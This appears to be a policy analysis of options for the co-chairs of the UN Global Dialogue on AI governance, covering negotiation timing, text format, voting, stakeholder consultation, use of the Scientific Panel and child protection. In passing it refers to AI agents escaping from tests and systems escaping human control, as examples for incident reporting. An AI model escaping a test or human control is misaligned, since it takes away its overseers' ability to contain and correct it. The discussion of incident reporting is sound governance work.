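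Recent UN negotiations suggest that a text by May is possible but unlikely. Williams and Mythen finished negotiations on the women's commission in less than six months. The ambassadors of Barbados and Malta needed almost seven months for their review of two UN bodies, and Chan and Gómez took more than seven months from their first meeting on the Dialogue to its adoption. Cha and Williams have about six and a half months before the session, and the major powers disagree more on their subject.

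The review gives the co-chairs roughly four more months. They could bring a nearly complete draft to New York in May, ask ministers to settle the few points that diplomats cannot, and finish by July, before most delegations go on holiday. This works only if governments believe in the July deadline. Otherwise governments will save their concessions for September, when the co-chairs will have no time to redraft.

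### A short list or a detailed text

The Assembly asked only for agreement on "priority areas", so the text could be very short. It might name areas such as child safety, AI incidents and access to computing power, and say little about what governments should do in each. Governments would then have fewer sentences to argue over, and diplomats without technical training could follow the talks. Global Partners Digital and five other organisations argued in April 2026 that the Dialogue needed focus to avoid becoming "another diffuse forum".

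But lists tend to grow during negotiations. The G77 might ask to add the environment, and the EU might agree in return for a mention of AI agents. After a few such exchanges, the list would be as long as the one in resolution 79/325 and would no longer identify any priorities. Cha and Williams could try to prevent this by getting governments to agree on a maximum length before anyone makes a proposal.

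A more detailed text would be more useful if governments could agree on it. On incidents, it might define a serious incident, list what a government should report and set a time limit. Companies would benefit from one definition instead of several, and governments could see whether others were keeping their promises. Camelli and de Mooij wanted this sort of detail in the annexes to their Roadmap, and wanted the Scientific Panel to help develop the annex on testing advanced models.

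Detailed discussion favours governments with many specialists. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker in the Geneva discussion on safety said that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, were not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. Diplomats from countries without one may have no instructions on how to define an incident, and would then either stay silent or follow their regional group. Schoemaker wants the UN to pay for expertise and travel so that these countries can participate fully, but the Dialogue has no budget for this.

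The most realistic choice is probably a short list with one practical step for each item. For incidents, for example, governments might agree to exchange their national definitions by a set date. No government would have to accept another's rules, and the exchange would show how much the definitions differ.

Schoemaker proposes a more ambitious step, peer review, in which governments examine each other's policies. UN members already do this for human rights through the Universal Periodic Review. Peer review needs no enforcement power and applies equally to every country. But many developing countries have little AI policy to examine. The United States did not take part in its own human rights review in November 2025 and is unlikely to welcome a review of its AI policy.

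### Consensus, a vote or a co-chairs' paper

Consensus would give the common understandings the most weight, but the United States, China or the G77 could delay the text. Cha and Williams might then keep removing disputed sentences until little of substance was left.

A vote would avoid this, and the 117 votes for the Scientific Panel's members suggest that the co-chairs could find a majority. Governments could keep stronger wording on safety if they were willing to lose American support, but they would then begin the Compact's review openly divided.

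The co-chairs could instead write a paper in their own names, as López and Tammsaar did after Geneva. No government could block it, but it would not meet the Assembly's instruction "to agree".

Even so, the possibility of a co-chairs' paper may help the negotiation, because a government that blocks agreement would lose its say over the wording that replaces it. But if Cha and Williams offer to write a paper too early, governments that want a weak result can wait for it.

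In March 2021 a UN cybersecurity group open to all member states adopted a report by consensus. Its chair, Jürg Lauber of Switzerland, issued a separate summary that included proposals on which governments had not agreed. Cha and Williams could do the same, sending the review a short agreed text along with their own fuller account of harder subjects, such as tests for advanced models. They would have to stop governments from moving everything difficult into the second document.

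### The old clusters or new themes

The first co-chairs put a lot of political care into their four clusters, which de Mooij credits with helping to keep all member states on board. Reusing the clusters would save weeks of argument and let Cha and Williams draw on the Geneva discussions and the 1,532 written submissions without sorting them again.

But López and Tammsaar designed the clusters for a discussion that had to cover every subject. A negotiator who outlines a text with them will end up with four broad headings and no priorities. The environment would also still lack a clear place, although five civil society coalitions want AI's environmental footprint to be a priority in New York, according to the Global Network Initiative.

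New themes would let the co-chairs respond to recent events, especially the incidents involving AI agents. Splitting up broad subjects such as "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", on which governments repeat familiar positions, could also get more specific answers from them. One session could cover what one government should tell another after an AI agent escapes from a test.

But every new theme would give governments another reason to dispute the agenda. The United States might object to including the environment, and Russia to anything that looked like outside scrutiny of its national controls. With so little time, Cha and Williams would do better to keep the four clusters for the public discussions in May and choose a few narrower questions for the consultations. They can identify topics for the Dialogue, but they would still need to persuade governments to negotiate on them.

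### How far to involve stakeholders

Only governments can agree on the common understandings, but the co-chairs can decide how much to consult others. They could publish each draft, invite written comments and hold a hearing before every round of talks. They could also let companies and civil society groups observe some meetings if governments do not object.

Companies know how they test their models and what has gone wrong with them, but few diplomats do. Civil society groups can point out harms that companies and governments don't want to discuss. Without their input, a text could be impossible to carry out or could leave out the people most affected. For example, a definition of an incident that covers only systems escaping human control would exclude a welfare system that wrongly refuses benefits to thousands of people.

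Diplomats find it harder to make concessions in front of an audience. If companies and campaigners attend every consultation, governments may bargain elsewhere and use the open meetings to repeat their positions. Russia has already said it wants the dialogue to be among governments.

A small advisory group could be a workable compromise. Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs Procedural Recommendations* (2026), signed by multiple organisations, points to the "sounding board" of stakeholders that the UN used in its recent review of digital development. Members of such a group could read drafts and warn the co-chairs about problems without taking part in the negotiation. Choosing them would be difficult because ten or fifteen people cannot represent every kind of organisation, and those left out may see the group as a way to keep them at a distance.

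The five coalitions that assessed the Geneva session suggested simpler measures. They wanted the new co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting open to all stakeholders that falls about midway between the two sessions. They also asked for online and regional consultations and for help with visas. Visa help is particularly important for a session in New York, because campaigners from developing countries whom the UN invites still need the US government to let them in. Online consultations would be the cheapest way to include people who cannot get visas, provided that the co-chairs hold them while governments can still change the text.

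The same coalitions proposed a working group on whether people can tell real content from AI-generated content, with specific results due before the New York session. The group would address one of the Scientific Panel's warnings, but Cha and Williams would have to organise another negotiation. They could probably get most of the benefit by asking the coalitions to write a paper instead.

### Using the Scientific Panel as a guide

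De Mooij mainly suggests that the co-chairs use the Scientific Panel's work to guide both the consultations and the structure of the session. The Panel's preliminary report suits this purpose well because all 40 experts had to agree on it and every government has received it. Cha and Williams could open each consultation with a finding and ask what governments should do together in response, which would leave less room for prepared speeches.

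AI incidents would be a good subject to try this on. One of the experts could explain the Hugging Face attack to governments. The governments would then discuss whom OpenAI should have told, how soon and through which channel. They could do so without first agreeing on whether AI threatens humanity.

The method works less well when governments have to choose between priorities. The Panel can tell them that tests of advanced models are becoming less reliable and that a country without clinics gains little from medical AI, but governments have to decide for themselves whether to spend limited money on better tests or on clinics. The co-chairs should not present that choice as a scientific question.

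The Panel's next annual report is to inform the New York session of the Dialogue, where its experts have to present it. If governments first see the report in May, it will come too late to shape the winter consultations, which will have to rely on the preliminary report of July 2026 and the Panel's short briefs. The co-chairs could ask the experts for further briefs by February, or use one of the Panel's updates to the General Assembly to share some of the new findings early.

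The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members, so the common understandings could lose American support if they include a sentence endorsing the Panel's conclusions. Cha and Williams could use the evidence in meetings but leave the Panel's name out of the disputed paragraphs. The G77 may also reasonably ask for more evidence from developing countries before it bases its priorities on the findings on jobs.

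### Starting with child protection

The Center on International Cooperation also highlights child protection as an area where the Dialogue could move towards practical cooperation. It would be a sensible place to start because governments widely supported it in Geneva, and Cha can draw on South Korea's experience with its AI Basic Act.

An early agreement would show governments that the co-chairs can produce a text, and it would let Cha and Williams learn to work together on a subject where mistakes are easier to repair. It might also help with human rights, because almost every UN member has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty, so G77 governments would find it hard to object to its language. The United States is the only member that has not ratified the convention, and American diplomats may prefer wording about children's safety instead.

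But success on child protection may not carry over to other subjects. No government defends using AI to make sexual images of children, whereas many openly defend their positions on export controls, technology transfer and voluntary rules for companies. Cha and Williams could spend two months on a statement that nobody opposes and make no progress on the harder disagreements. Governments might also cite that statement as proof of the Dialogue's success and lose interest in the other subjects.

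The co-chairs could make the subject a better test by including one disputed question, such as whether a company should test an AI system before children can use it, as Guterres has already proposed in his AI Child Safety Pledge. If the United States accepted the principle for children, the co-chairs could ask whether it should apply to other dangerous uses. If the United States refused, they would know by early spring that mandatory testing had no chance of consensus, and would still have time to write a different text.
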